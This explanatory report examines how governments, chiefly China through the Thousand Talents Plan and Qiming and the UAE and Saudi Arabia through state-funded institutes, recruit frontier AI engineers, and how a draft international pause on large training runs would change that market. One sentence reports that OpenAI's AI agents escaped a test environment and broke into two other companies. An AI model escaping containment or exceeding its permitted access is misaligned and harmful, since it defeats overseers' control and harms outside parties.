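# State recruitment of frontier AI engineers and the prospect of a pause

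## What a state bid for AI engineers is, and whom a pause would release

Frontier AI engineers are the researchers and engineers with hands-on experience building the most capable current AI models. There are perhaps a few thousand of them, and most work for private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States or DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Several governments want more of them. China offers appointments and grants. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia hire through well-funded state-backed employers, while the United Kingdom, Canada and others rely mostly on visas and research chairs.

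The competition would change if states agreed to a pause, meaning a halt to training AI models above a set scale, with or without limits on research. A pause would make some engineers' usual work unlawful or pointless, and they would be more open to offers than engineers who still had work to do. No such pause is in force, so any account of its effects on engineers is inference from draft treaties and precedent.

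### Defining a state bid

A state bid is an offer that a government makes, funds or directs in order to bring a particular kind of expert into its country or service. An AI company's offer of several million dollars to an engineer is not a state bid, because the company is spending its shareholders' money for its own commercial ends, however much its home country benefits. Ordinary skilled immigration is not a state bid either, because the government admits anyone who meets general criteria, such as a degree, a job offer or a minimum salary, rather than seeking a particular kind of expert.

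The words "or service" matter because an engineer can work for a foreign state without moving there. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to remotely operate chips in a third. If a government paid for that arrangement to get the employee's skills, it would be a state bid even though the employee wouldn't need a visa.

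Some offers are harder to classify, such as a state-owned company's advert for a machine learning engineer. The advert is a state bid if a ministry has told the company to hire people who have trained frontier models, or covers a salary that the company's business could not support. State ownership alone is not enough. A national railway that wants someone to forecast ticket demand is hiring for its own business, and would post the same advert under private owners. Outsiders will seldom see a ministry's instruction, so they have to infer it from signs such as pay far above the company's norm or a job with no obvious link to its products, and some cases will stay doubtful.

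A government visa open to all scientists is an offer, but not a bid for AI engineers, because botanists qualify on the same terms. It would become such a bid if the government reserved places for AI specialists or sent officials to approach them. The United States once made a similarly targeted bid through visas alone. Its Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992, which Scher and colleagues cite, provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other high-technology fields.

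A ministry that pays a recruiter a fee for each AI engineer hired is making a state bid, even if the job is at a private firm and the engineer never learns that the ministry was involved. The fee also gives the recruiter a reason to seek people out abroad, which makes this active recruitment rather than admitting those who apply unprompted. If the ministry paid the same fee for any unemployed person who found work, it would be running an ordinary employment policy.

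Many state bids come from talent programs, which are standing government schemes that make such offers under published or internal rules. A minister's one-off approach to a famous researcher is also a state bid.

### What a state can offer

A government can offer four things in a bid: money, an employer with computing power, the right to live in the country, and tax relief. Most bids combine several of these.

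A state can offer money as salary, a signing bonus, a research grant or a house, but money is also what a private rival can most easily match. An old precedent for such hiring is Project Overcast (also called Operation Paperclip), a secret program through which the United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War. Scher and colleagues treat it as evidence that a state can steer researchers by paying them well.

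Frontier engineers cannot do much of their work without an employer that has computing power. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips, and so does finding out whether a new idea is any good. Scher (2026) reports in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail at larger scale, and that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale at which engineers apply them. A well-paid post at an institute with few chips is therefore a weak offer to someone who wants to stay at the frontier, though not a worthless one. Scher also cites a study of the innovations behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed around half of them with less computing capacity than that of eight H100s (widely used Nvidia AI chips), which a modest laboratory can afford.

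Only a government can grant the right to live in a country. That right could matter more than salary to an engineer whose current visa depends on a job that a pause has just ended, particularly if it covers the engineer's family, though it may matter little to someone with a secure passport.

Tax relief usually means a reduced rate on a newcomer's income for a fixed number of years. An engineer who earns $1 million and pays 45 percent of it in tax keeps $550,000, but would keep $800,000 at a special rate of 20 percent. An employer in a country that taxed the engineer at 45 percent would have to pay about $1.45 million to match that. The treasury loses $250,000 a year if the engineer would have come anyway, but gains $200,000 a year if the engineer came because of the relief. The share of recruits who would not have come without a program is called its additionality, and the value of any of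 these offers to the state depends largely on that share.

### Tacit know-how

Governments bid for experienced engineers to get their tacit know-how, which is skill gained by practice. This skill is not fully written down, so it moves mainly when people move, and a government that trained its own people from published papers would lack some of it. In AI, much of it is judgement about large training runs: which of many promising small experiments deserve an expensive test, how to mix the training data, and whether a run that looks wrong after three weeks will recover. A team that has done this before avoids mistakes that would waste months of a new team's time and computing power.

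The evidence for its importance is indirect. If small experiments reliably predicted the results of large ones, anyone with the papers and enough chips could follow a recipe. The failures at scale that Scher describes suggest that papers and chips are not enough. But companies have published a good deal about models such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and a state can learn whatever is in those reports without recruiting anyone.

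The larger doubt is how much AI research will still depend on human engineers. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Scher expects that by the time any agreement takes effect, AI systems will be doing much or perhaps all AI research. An engineer who leaves a company loses access to its internal models, which account for a growing part of the engineer's productivity. A government might then get more from a copied model than from a hired engineer. Bidding for people makes most sense while they still supply judgement that the available models lack, and nobody knows how long that will last.

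### What a pause would stop and what it would permit

As of December 2026, a pause has little political support. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Reuters counted more than 1,100 signatories that day, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by early August. Nolan (2026) reported that the signatories want the tools in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

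Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for AI development to slow down now, but not to halt. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. It calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Even this proposal was received coolly outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). On September 29, six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). President Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), and a pause would not hold for long without both countries.

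The most detailed picture of what a pause would contain is the draft by Scher and colleagues, who themselves write that the political will for it does not yet exist. It measures training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a training run uses:

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Lawful with approval and monitoring |
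| Below 10²² FLOP | Lawful without either |

The upper limit is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a small unmonitored cluster could not easily get round the ban.

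A limit on training alone would leave many frontier engineers at work. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today (3⁴ = 81). Researchers who find more efficient methods would become more valuable under such a cap, while those who run the largest training jobs would have the least to do.

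For this reason the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, techniques for training across scattered sites that inspectors could miss, and work on better AI chips and how to make them. The draft bars states from assisting the prohibited part of this research and provides for monitoring the employment of people who used to do it. It would therefore idle the people who design training methods, including the later stages of training that turn a raw model into a useful product, and some chip designers whom few would call AI engineers.

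Much AI work would stay lawful during a pause. Companies could still "serve existing models", in Scher's phrase, so the engineers who keep a chatbot running could continue their work. So could those who build products on top of existing models, or narrow systems for drug discovery, medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, which the draft encourages. Safety research would be lawful where it does not also make models more capable. The draft makes progress on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) one of the conditions for lifting restrictions, so a pause probably could not end without such research. Verification would also create jobs, because inspectors would need people who can recognize a forbidden training method in a company's code, and the obvious candidates are people who used to write such methods.

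Scher guesses that the total effort going into frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level once it became a crime, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate is of effort, not of how many people would leave, since an engineer whose project stops may move to another at the same company. This has already happened on a small scale at Anthropic, which delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and moved staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, The Straits Times reported. OpenAI also stopped training for a time in July, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both companies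 stopped voluntarily and could decide when to restart, whereas a company facing a ten-year halt would have much less reason to keep paying people whose specialty it could no longer use.

### How many people are involved

Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have "on the order of 5,000" technical staff. They started from the lists of contributors that companies publish with their models: 1,135 names for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, and 199, 177 and 168 for the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. These add up to 2,708. They raised the total because Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough to include, and other companies may have suitable people.

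Nearly half of the estimate is therefore an allowance for people who appear on no list. The count of listed people is also imprecise, because companies differ in whom they credit, some contributors will have changed employers since, and some of those named may have managed budgets rather than worked as engineers. The three Chinese lists contain a fifth of the names, which may reflect crediting habits as much as the size of the workforce. The estimate shows that the group numbers in the thousands, but it is not much more precise than that.

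Within this group, the authors expect a much smaller number of people, likely in the hundreds, to be critical to frontier development. They cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said that "sub-150" people were worth trusting with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. This is one well-placed person's judgement about project leaders, and a different question would have produced a different number. A much broader count is the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences. Many have never worked on a frontier model, though some could learn. Scher estimates that the population that matters is in the thousands or tens of thousands.

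None of these figures is a count of the engineers a pause would idle. The 5,000 include people whose work would remain lawful and omit the chip researchers whose work a pause would prohibit. How many of the idled engineers would go abroad is a separate question. A government would presumably approach the critical few hundred first, and it could draw up an initial list of candidates from the same published credits.

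## China's Thousand Talents Plan and its successors

China recruited scientists from abroad long before frontier AI existed. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research body, started its Hundred Talents Plan in 1994, and the education ministry began endowing professorships under the Changjiang Scholar Program in 1998. Many Hundred Talents awardees rarely turned up at the academy, and few people joined the Changjiang program full-time. In 2007 Li Yuanchao became head of the Communist Party's Organization Department, which controls senior appointments, and proposed a larger program under the party's direction. It began in 2008 as the Thousand Talents Plan. The US National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) traces this history.

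### How a candidate got in

The Central Organization Department's 2008 *Interim Measures for Recruiting High-Level Overseas Talent* set out the procedure. A working group drawn from at least eighteen ministries, party bodies and academies approved recruits, and an office inside the Organization Department did the daily work. The target was to recruit about 2,000 people in five to ten years.

Each year the office collected requests from ministries and local governments and compiled a catalogue of the specialists each field would need, with the posts and money available for them. A university, research institute, state-owned company or bank, or high-tech business park then looked for a suitable person and reached a preliminary understanding with them. This employer sent the nomination to the ministry responsible for its sector, which had experts assess the candidate and passed a recommendation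 to the office. The office consulted other departments, and the working group made its decision before the employer signed a contract. People could also nominate themselves, but the office handled those cases one by one.

A candidate normally needed a doctorate from abroad and had to be 55 or younger. Within those limits, the plan was open to people with the rank of professor at a well-known foreign university, senior technical or managerial staff at well-known companies, founders with their own technology, and anyone else the country urgently needed.

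The government actively searched for candidates. The 2008 rules required a single database of specialists abroad, and according to the National Academies, education counselors in Chinese embassies had to list Chinese-born talent in their area and find out who was "inclined to return". The city of Beijing promised 500 recruits in five years, and Jinan, an inland provincial capital, promised 150, which was more than it could recruit. Missing such targets reportedly did not harm officials' careers. Anecdotal evidence suggests that personal ties brought in more people than publicity did.

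### What each track paid and required

The plan soon had several tracks. The office published separate rules for part-time recruits (*Detailed Rules for Short-Term Projects*) and for researchers aged 40 or under (*Detailed Rules for Recruiting Young High-Level Overseas Talent*). Another track recruited foreigners not of Chinese descent, under the Central Organization Department's *Detailed Rules for the "Thousand Talents Program" High-Level Foreign Expert Project* (2011).

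| Track | Minimum work in China | Lump sum from central government | Research money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | Six months a year in 2008, later nine | 1 million yuan | About 3.5 million yuan |
| Short-term | Two months a year for three years | 500,000 yuan | None listed |
| Young researchers | Full-time | 500,000 yuan | 1–3 million yuan |
| Foreign experts | Nine months a year for three years | 1 million yuan | 3–5 million yuan, from the employer |

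One million yuan was worth about $140,000 at the 2024 exchange rate. The long-term research figure is the National Academies' estimate for a typical package, which also included about 400,000 yuan a year in extra salary. A separate track, run through the business parks, accepted entrepreneurs who had started a company abroad and controlled its core technology.

Short-term recruits signed their contracts before the employer applied, and the contracts had to specify who would own any resulting intellectual property. If they later moved to China full-time, they could receive another 500,000 yuan. Young researchers went through a postal review and an interview, and the organizers then posted the names of those chosen so that others could object. A foreign expert who broke the contract lost further support and had to repay part of the lump sum.

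Local governments often paid more than the central government. *Overview of Major Talent Programs*, a university guide from about January 2018, lists what recruits could collect in Shenzhen, a technology center in Guangdong province. These are the personal awards, in millions of yuan:

| Track | Central government | Guangdong | Shenzhen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
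| Short-term | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.75 |
| Young researchers | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.75 |

A long-term recruit could therefore receive about $630,000 at the 2024 exchange rate, of which the central government supplied less than a quarter. Shenzhen also offered a rent allowance or a rent-free flat for up to three years. Its Longgang district extended the free housing to ten years. After working there for all ten years, a recruit with an outstanding record and local household registration could keep the flat or take 6 million yuan. For five years, long-term recruits could also deduct allowances for housing, moving and their children's schooling from taxable income.

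These sums were large for a professor but would have meant a pay cut for a frontier AI engineer with a private offer of several million dollars. The awards also gave researchers less reason to give up their jobs abroad, because Shenzhen put short-term recruits in the same class as young researchers who had done so.

### Why part-time posts troubled the United States

Li had expected party leadership to bring people home for good, and at first the plan had only a full-time track. But in a sample of 501 of the first 1,500 participants, which the National Academies cite, 73.5 percent were part-time. A tenured professor could spend the summer in China while keeping an American salary, laboratory and pension.

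The US government objected to part-time recruitment more than to people leaving altogether. Someone who studies in the United States and then goes home transfers knowledge once, as the National Academies put it, while a part-time recruit can do so repeatedly and may build a laboratory in China that mirrors the American one. For example, a chemist who left an American university for Beijing in 2012 would take what they knew then, some of which would soon go out of date. A colleague who kept the American post and worked two months a year in Beijing could also take the unpublished results of 2013 and 2014, which American grants may have paid for. At a 2019 hearing, a US Senate panel complained of "shadow labs" in China that used and patented American advances before they became public, Magnier reported in the South China Morning Post.

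The short-term contract also raised a problem over who owned inventions. American universities usually claim what their staff invent, and the short-term contract had to assign ownership too, so a professor who signed agreements with both employers could have promised them the same invention.

The same reasoning applies to AI companies, since an engineer who secretly took a second post would keep access to internal models, which a departing engineer loses. But part-time recruitment suits academics better, because companies can forbid second jobs, whereas universities have long allowed professors to consult and hold visiting posts.

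### The US investigations and their critics

The FBI warned universities about foreign targeting of campuses in 2011 and circulated a note on Chinese talent programs in 2015. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, became aware of foreign interference in work it paid for. The Energy Department barred its employees and contractors from certain foreign programs in June 2019, and by that November the FBI had counterintelligence agents in all 56 of its field offices, Magnier reported. By June 2020 the NIH had looked into 189 scientists.

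The Senate panel found participants who had hidden their membership from their employers, and one who had stolen proprietary information on military jet engines. Some contracts forbade recruits to tell their home university about the award. Dean Boyd, a spokesperson for the US counterintelligence center, later told Reuters that acquiring top talent "is often just as good as acquiring the technology itself". That complaint applies equally to scientists who break no law.

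Critics replied that most recruitment was lawful, and US officials told Reuters that poaching talent is not illegal. University researchers risk breaking the law if they hide a Chinese affiliation while taking federal money, share proprietary information or violate export controls. In the best-known prosecution, a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a former chair of Harvard's chemistry department, in December 2021 of lying about his ties to the plan. Prosecutors did not allege that he had passed on secrets. Prosecutors dropped their case against a former Cleveland Clinic researcher about a year after the arrest. Michael Lauer, who oversaw the NIH's outside grants, said that the plan itself was not a threat but that participants should disclose their involvement.

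Evidence on where recruits went also partly supports the critics. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studied nearly 3,600 awardees of the young researchers' track and found that the vast majority received civilian-oriented job offers. The track is therefore unlikely to have been mainly a way to staff weapons laboratories, but the finding does not show whether recruits in civilian posts brought something that belonged to a former employer.

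Critics also argue that enforcement drove scientists toward China. The Justice Department began a prosecution drive called the China Initiative in 2018 and ended it in February 2022, after conceding that it had fed a perception of bias. Nick Marro, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, warned that efforts to stop leaks through the movement of talent could turn into "ethnically-charged witch hunts". A Chinese-born scientist who had joined no program could still feel under suspicion, and so have a reason to take the next Chinese offer. Even Strider, which sells protection against foreign recruitment, lists tighter immigration policy and a political climate that constrains some Chinese-born researchers among the reasons people return to China (*The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan*).

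People familiar with China's programs told Reuters that some scientists with foreign citizenship or residency stayed away for fear of a US investigation. US enforcement could therefore push some people out of the United States and stop others from signing with China, but these accounts don't establish which group was larger.

US rules have since become stricter for academics. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires federally funded researchers to disclose any foreign talent program they belong to, and in effect bars them from joining those sponsored by China. The rules are hard to apply because the programs keep changing their names and the Defense Department has stopped updating its lists of them, according to the National Academies. A congressional committee complained in *Fox in the Henhouse* that the department had listed only a small fraction of the known programs.

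Few of these rules apply to frontier AI engineers. The rules generally cover federally funded research, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* explains, and engineers at companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic mostly do privately funded work. They are instead subject to their employment contracts, trade-secret law and export controls.

### From the Thousand Talents Plan to its successors

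China responded to the scrutiny by saying less about the plan publicly. The human resources ministry stopped publishing totals around 2017, according to Khang's (2025) *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, and the government stopped promoting the plan in 2018. The ministry had counted 5,208 recruits by 2015, and Chinese media put the total at 8,000 in 2018, four times the original target. Khang, who works for Strider, also cites a figure of at least 60,000 people recruited from overseas by national and local programs combined between 2008 and 2016.

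In January 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology (2019) announced a reorganized High-End Foreign Expert Recruitment Plan. The National Academies report that China folded five tracks of the Thousand Talents Plan into it, and CSET's public tracker of Chinese talent programs marks the old tracks as "absorbed". The new plan gives priority to technologies in which China depends on foreign suppliers, but it also covers health care, finance and farming. Foreigners cannot apply themselves, so a Chinese company, university or institute must apply for them, as CSET's *Translation Snapshot: Chinese Overseas Talent Recruitment* (2023) notes.

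The old tracks had mostly recruited people born in China, so a plan for foreign experts was an odd place for them, and their offers reappeared in several places. The clearest case is a fund for young overseas scientists that the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, set up in 2021. Its first guide, issued that year, offered 1 to 3 million yuan for research to people of about 40 or under with a doctorate and three years' work abroad, nearly the same terms as the young researchers' track. Another successor, Qiming ("Enlightenment"), was much less visible.

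### Qiming

Most of what outsiders know about Qiming comes from an August 2023 Reuters investigation, which the South China Morning Post carried as *Tech war*. Reporters reviewed more than 500 government documents from 2019 to 2023 and spoke to people with knowledge of the program. They concluded that Qiming was the main replacement for the Thousand Talents Plan and that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversaw it. A Communist Party department had overseen the earlier plan.

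Qiming recruits in scientific and technological fields, including "sensitive" or "classified" ones such as semiconductors. Three people told Reuters that signing bonuses were typically 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and that recruits could also get home-buying subsidies. One of the three said most of those selected had studied at leading American universities and had at least one doctorate.

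The Thousand Talents Plan had published the names of its young recruits and invited objections. Qiming does not publicize awardees and does not appear on central government websites, but local governments mention it in their documents, and one Beijing university named a semiconductor researcher as a 2021 recipient. Thousands of people had applied, but Reuters could not establish how many Qiming had recruited. The ministry did not answer questions, so the bonus figures come from unnamed sources.

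Private recruiters did some of the searching. Reuters found more than a dozen advertisements for Qiming candidates on LinkedIn and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. On a network for academics, a headhunting firm in Hangzhou offered researchers up to 15 million yuan in rewards and promised "diamonds, bags, cars and houses" to anyone who recommended a successful candidate. Recruiters' advertisements are weak evidence of what the state pays. A directive from the city of Huzhou, which is better evidence, promised employers up to 1.5 million yuan if Qiming accepted a candidate they had recommended.

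Provinces and cities also ran their own schemes. Zhejiang province's Kunpeng Plan aimed to attract 200 technology experts in five years and had recruited 48 by June 2022. In Wenzhou, a city in Zhejiang, the authorities were prepared to invest up to 200 million yuan in each Kunpeng recruit, including start-up funding, housing and a personal reward.

Not all award winners went to China. Zhuji, a smaller city in Zhejiang, reported more than 200 applicants in October 2022, mainly for Qiming, and said that only eight of the previous year's successful candidates had returned. The report does not give the total number of successful candidates, so the share who returned cannot be calculated from it. Two of Reuters' sources said that many Chinese chip experts overseas were wary of China's political environment and its weaker position in chip development. One said that experts worried the programs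 "could change overnight". Chinese chip companies sometimes offer wary experts jobs at their foreign offices instead, according to people familiar with the matter. Such an offer would still be a state bid if the government funded or directed it.

### Offers in 2025 and 2026

China now makes some of its offers openly again. Over the past two years it has introduced "lucrative research grants" and a visa for scientists, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). This visa, the K visa, has been available since October 2025 to young foreigners with a background in science or technology, and it does not require an invitation from a Chinese employer. The R visa, which dates from 2013, was for people whose professions and employers appeared on official lists.

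The K visa makes it easier to come to China to look for work, but it does not provide a job, money or computing power. It is open to every scientific field, so it is not aimed at AI engineers in particular. It also makes no difference to Chinese citizens abroad, who have always been the programs' main target, because they need no visa to go home.

The science foundation's overseas fund is a more substantial offer. Its 2026 guide sets the award at 1 to 3 million yuan over three years, the same range as in 2021. Applicants must have been born in 1986 or later and hold a doctorate. They also normally need to have spent three unbroken years since the doctorate in a formal teaching or research post abroad. A post in a well-known company's research division counts. The fund is open to people who are not of Chinese descent. Under the 2024 rules, which the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics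 circulated to its departments, winners had to resign from their overseas job and work full-time in China for at least three years. This ruled out keeping an overseas job while also working in China, the arrangement that had caused the most trouble with Washington.

According to Strider, China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) proposes a "world-class talent engine" that would attract leading experts with research autonomy, globally competitive pay and good working conditions. It also proposes an immigration system for high-tech talent, which would make the path from recruitment to settlement faster and more formal. These are general aims, and an engineer weighing an offer would still need to know the salary, the employer and how many chips would be available.

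Strider reports that Shenzhen offers qualified returnees tax breaks and more than $700,000 in subsidies, a little more than a long-term recruit could collect there in 2018. Shanghai's Pudong district is providing roughly $14.7 million in project funding for top young scientists and engineers. Other Shanghai districts offer living allowances of up to nearly $300,000, and cheap or free office space for a start-up, to people with doctorates who have held senior positions abroad. Strider has a commercial interest in making such recruitment look formidable, but these sums are in line with what local governments published in earlier years.

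### How far the offers reach AI engineers

Few of China's national programs single out AI. CSET's tracker lists more than forty, in fields from meteorology to food safety, and only two have AI in their names. These are a training camp and an expert forum, both part of a scheme to train AI specialists at Chinese universities. The secret programs may differ, but Reuters' sources said Qiming covered chips and other sensitive technologies, and the successful candidates Reuters could identify were semiconductor researchers. Since October 2022, US rules have restricted chip specialists who are US citizens or permanent residents from supporting advanced chip development in China, which makes them harder to recruit.

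The general programs admit AI specialists, but on terms designed for academics. A 33-year-old engineer who earned a doctorate at 28 and has worked in an American AI company's research division ever since would meet the main published conditions of the science foundation's fund. A 29-year-old colleague with a bachelor's degree and five years' experience running large training jobs would be ineligible because they have no doctorate, even though a frontier laboratory might value them more.

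Shenzhen's 2016 criteria had the same bias. A recent doctorate from one of the world's top 150 universities and a three-year local contract were enough for an award of 1.6 million yuan. The higher classes included Nobel laureates, chief conductors of famous orchestras and coaches of Olympic champions, but the criteria did not mention experience in training AI models. That omission is unsurprising for 2016, and a city could change its criteria in weeks.

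An engineer without a doctorate is more likely to hear from a company. Strider reports that Chinese firms now send recruiters around the world, authorized to match or exceed local salaries. Many of these approaches are ordinary private hiring, but Khang argues that the party still influences them through a committee of about 150 recruitment industry leaders, which it set up in 2021 under a business federation. The head of BOSS Zhipin, one of China's largest hiring platforms, chairs the committee. Khang has seen recruiters at member firms approach employees of American companies hundreds of times.

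A seat on a party-run committee does not prove that the state ordered or paid for any particular approach. Khang's evidence also concerns industry as a whole. Strider matched the nearly 1,800 technologies in a 2015 Chinese industrial roadmap to the skills of at least 1.1 million people at leading foreign companies. That is more than 200 times the estimated technical staff of the top AI companies.

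## Recruitment by the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The UAE and Saudi Arabia recruit mainly by setting up universities, institutes and companies, giving them money and computing power, and leaving their managers to choose the staff. In China's programs, by contrast, officials approve each candidate and attach an award to the post. A new engineer in the Gulf signs an ordinary contract and may deal with the state only over a visa. The job still counts as state recruitment if the government pays for it in order to bring in AI expertise. Contractors hired former US intelligence staff for the UAE in much the same way in the 2010s.

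Six employers account for most of the AI research that the two states support:

| Employer | Country | Owner or funder | Started | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBZUAI | UAE | Abu Dhabi government | 2019 | K2; Jais, with G42 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | Abu Dhabi government | 2020 | Falcon |
| G42 | UAE | State and private shareholders | 2018 | Jais |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | Public Investment Fund | 2025 | ALLaM, from SDAIA |
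| SDAIA | Saudi Arabia | Saudi government | 2019 | ALLaM |
| KAUST | Saudi Arabia | State endowment | 2009 | AceGPT, with Chinese partners |

### Employers in the UAE

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) hired its leaders from abroad. Its president, Eric Xing, had been a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, and its provost, Timothy Baldwin, came from the University of Melbourne. By 2025 MBZUAI had roughly 100 professors.

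The university trains its large models at its Institute of Foundation Models, which in 2025 had offices in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Silicon Valley. The California office can hire engineers who would never move to the Gulf. Someone who leaves Google for it can stay in the same house and keep their children in the same school while working for an institute that Abu Dhabi funds. Chips that stay in California also need no export license.

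In September 2026 the institute released K2 Horizon, a family of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training), according to Bayoumi (2026), in *Mohamed bin Zayed University Launches Six AI Models for the World*. The record claimed in the title of Combs (2026), *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, covers only models that meet the strict standard of "fully open". The institute published its training data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Abu Dhabi AI Institute Releases Fully Open-Source Models With Training Data, Code* (2026). DeepSeek-V3 is larger, at 671 billion parameters, but DeepSeek did not release its training data.

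Publishing so much gives away part of what Abu Dhabi paid for, because other countries can learn from it without hiring the staff.

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is the research arm of an Abu Dhabi government council. It works in about ten fields and became known for AI in 2023 with its Falcon models. TII trained the largest, which had 180 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text) with up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times the upper limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A three-year-old state institute had therefore already completed a training run that a pause on those terms would prohibit.

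Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, placed the large Falcon between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, depending on the test. That was a good result for a new team, though GPT-4 was already six months old. TII then turned to smaller models. The largest had 10 billion parameters in its December 2024 release and 34 billion in its May 2025 release.

G42 is a commercial group partly owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. The group has more than 20,000 employees, but most work in health care. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, came from the American software company MicroStrategy. In 2023, a G42 subsidiary built Jais, an Arabic and English model, with MBZUAI and the American chip company Cerebras.

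Running data centers for G42's paying customers is ordinary commercial work, but a job on a government-subsidized team building models would be part of a state recruitment effort. G42 has stayed close to Nvidia, its main chip supplier. In July 2026 it joined an alliance that Nvidia had started, and Xiao called frontier open models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

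### Employers in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has put much of its effort into one company, Humain. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched it in May 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. The chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously built a mobile network in Japan for Rakuten. Humain runs data centers, sells software and develops models. Soon after the launch, it announced an order for 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, also lists a $5 billion infrastructure deal between Humain and Amazon's cloud business.

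Humain's main model, ALLaM, came from the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government body that reports to the prime minister. SDAIA's researchers made early versions by further training Meta's Llama 2 on Arabic and English text. This takes far less computing power and experience than building a large model from scratch, so ALLaM is weak evidence that the team could train a frontier model. SDAIA also enforces the kingdom's data protection law, and it has more to offer a policy specialist than an engineer who runs large training jobs.

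King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) is a graduate university on the Red Sea coast with about 200 professors across all the sciences. In 2021 it hired Jürgen Schmidhuber to direct its AI initiative. Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist who co-invented the LSTM, a neural network design that dominated language processing until the late 2010s. KAUST ordered a supercomputer with 2,800 Nvidia GH200 chips, which is large for a university but much smaller than frontier companies' clusters.

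In 2023 KAUST released AceGPT, an Arabic model it had developed with a university in Shenzhen, China. That October, the Financial Times reported that some KAUST academics feared Chinese ties would endanger the university's access to American chips. Many of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, so a Gulf employer that depends on those chips may have to turn away people it would otherwise hire.

The best-known recruits at all six employers are professors and executives. They bring prestige and can attract students, but few had recently trained a frontier model at a company such as OpenAI or Google.

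### Pay, tax and the right to stay

The six employers disclose little about what they pay researchers, but neither country taxes salaries. To match a $1 million salary in Abu Dhabi, an employer in a country with a 45 percent income tax rate would have to pay about $1.82 million. KAUST also houses its staff on campus and runs a school for their children.

Americans gain much less from the lack of income tax in Abu Dhabi than Canadians or Indians do, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. For 2025, an unmarried American earning $1 million there would have owed roughly $300,000 in federal tax, even after excluding the first $130,000 earned abroad. The main saving would have been state income tax, which is about $100,000 in California at that salary.

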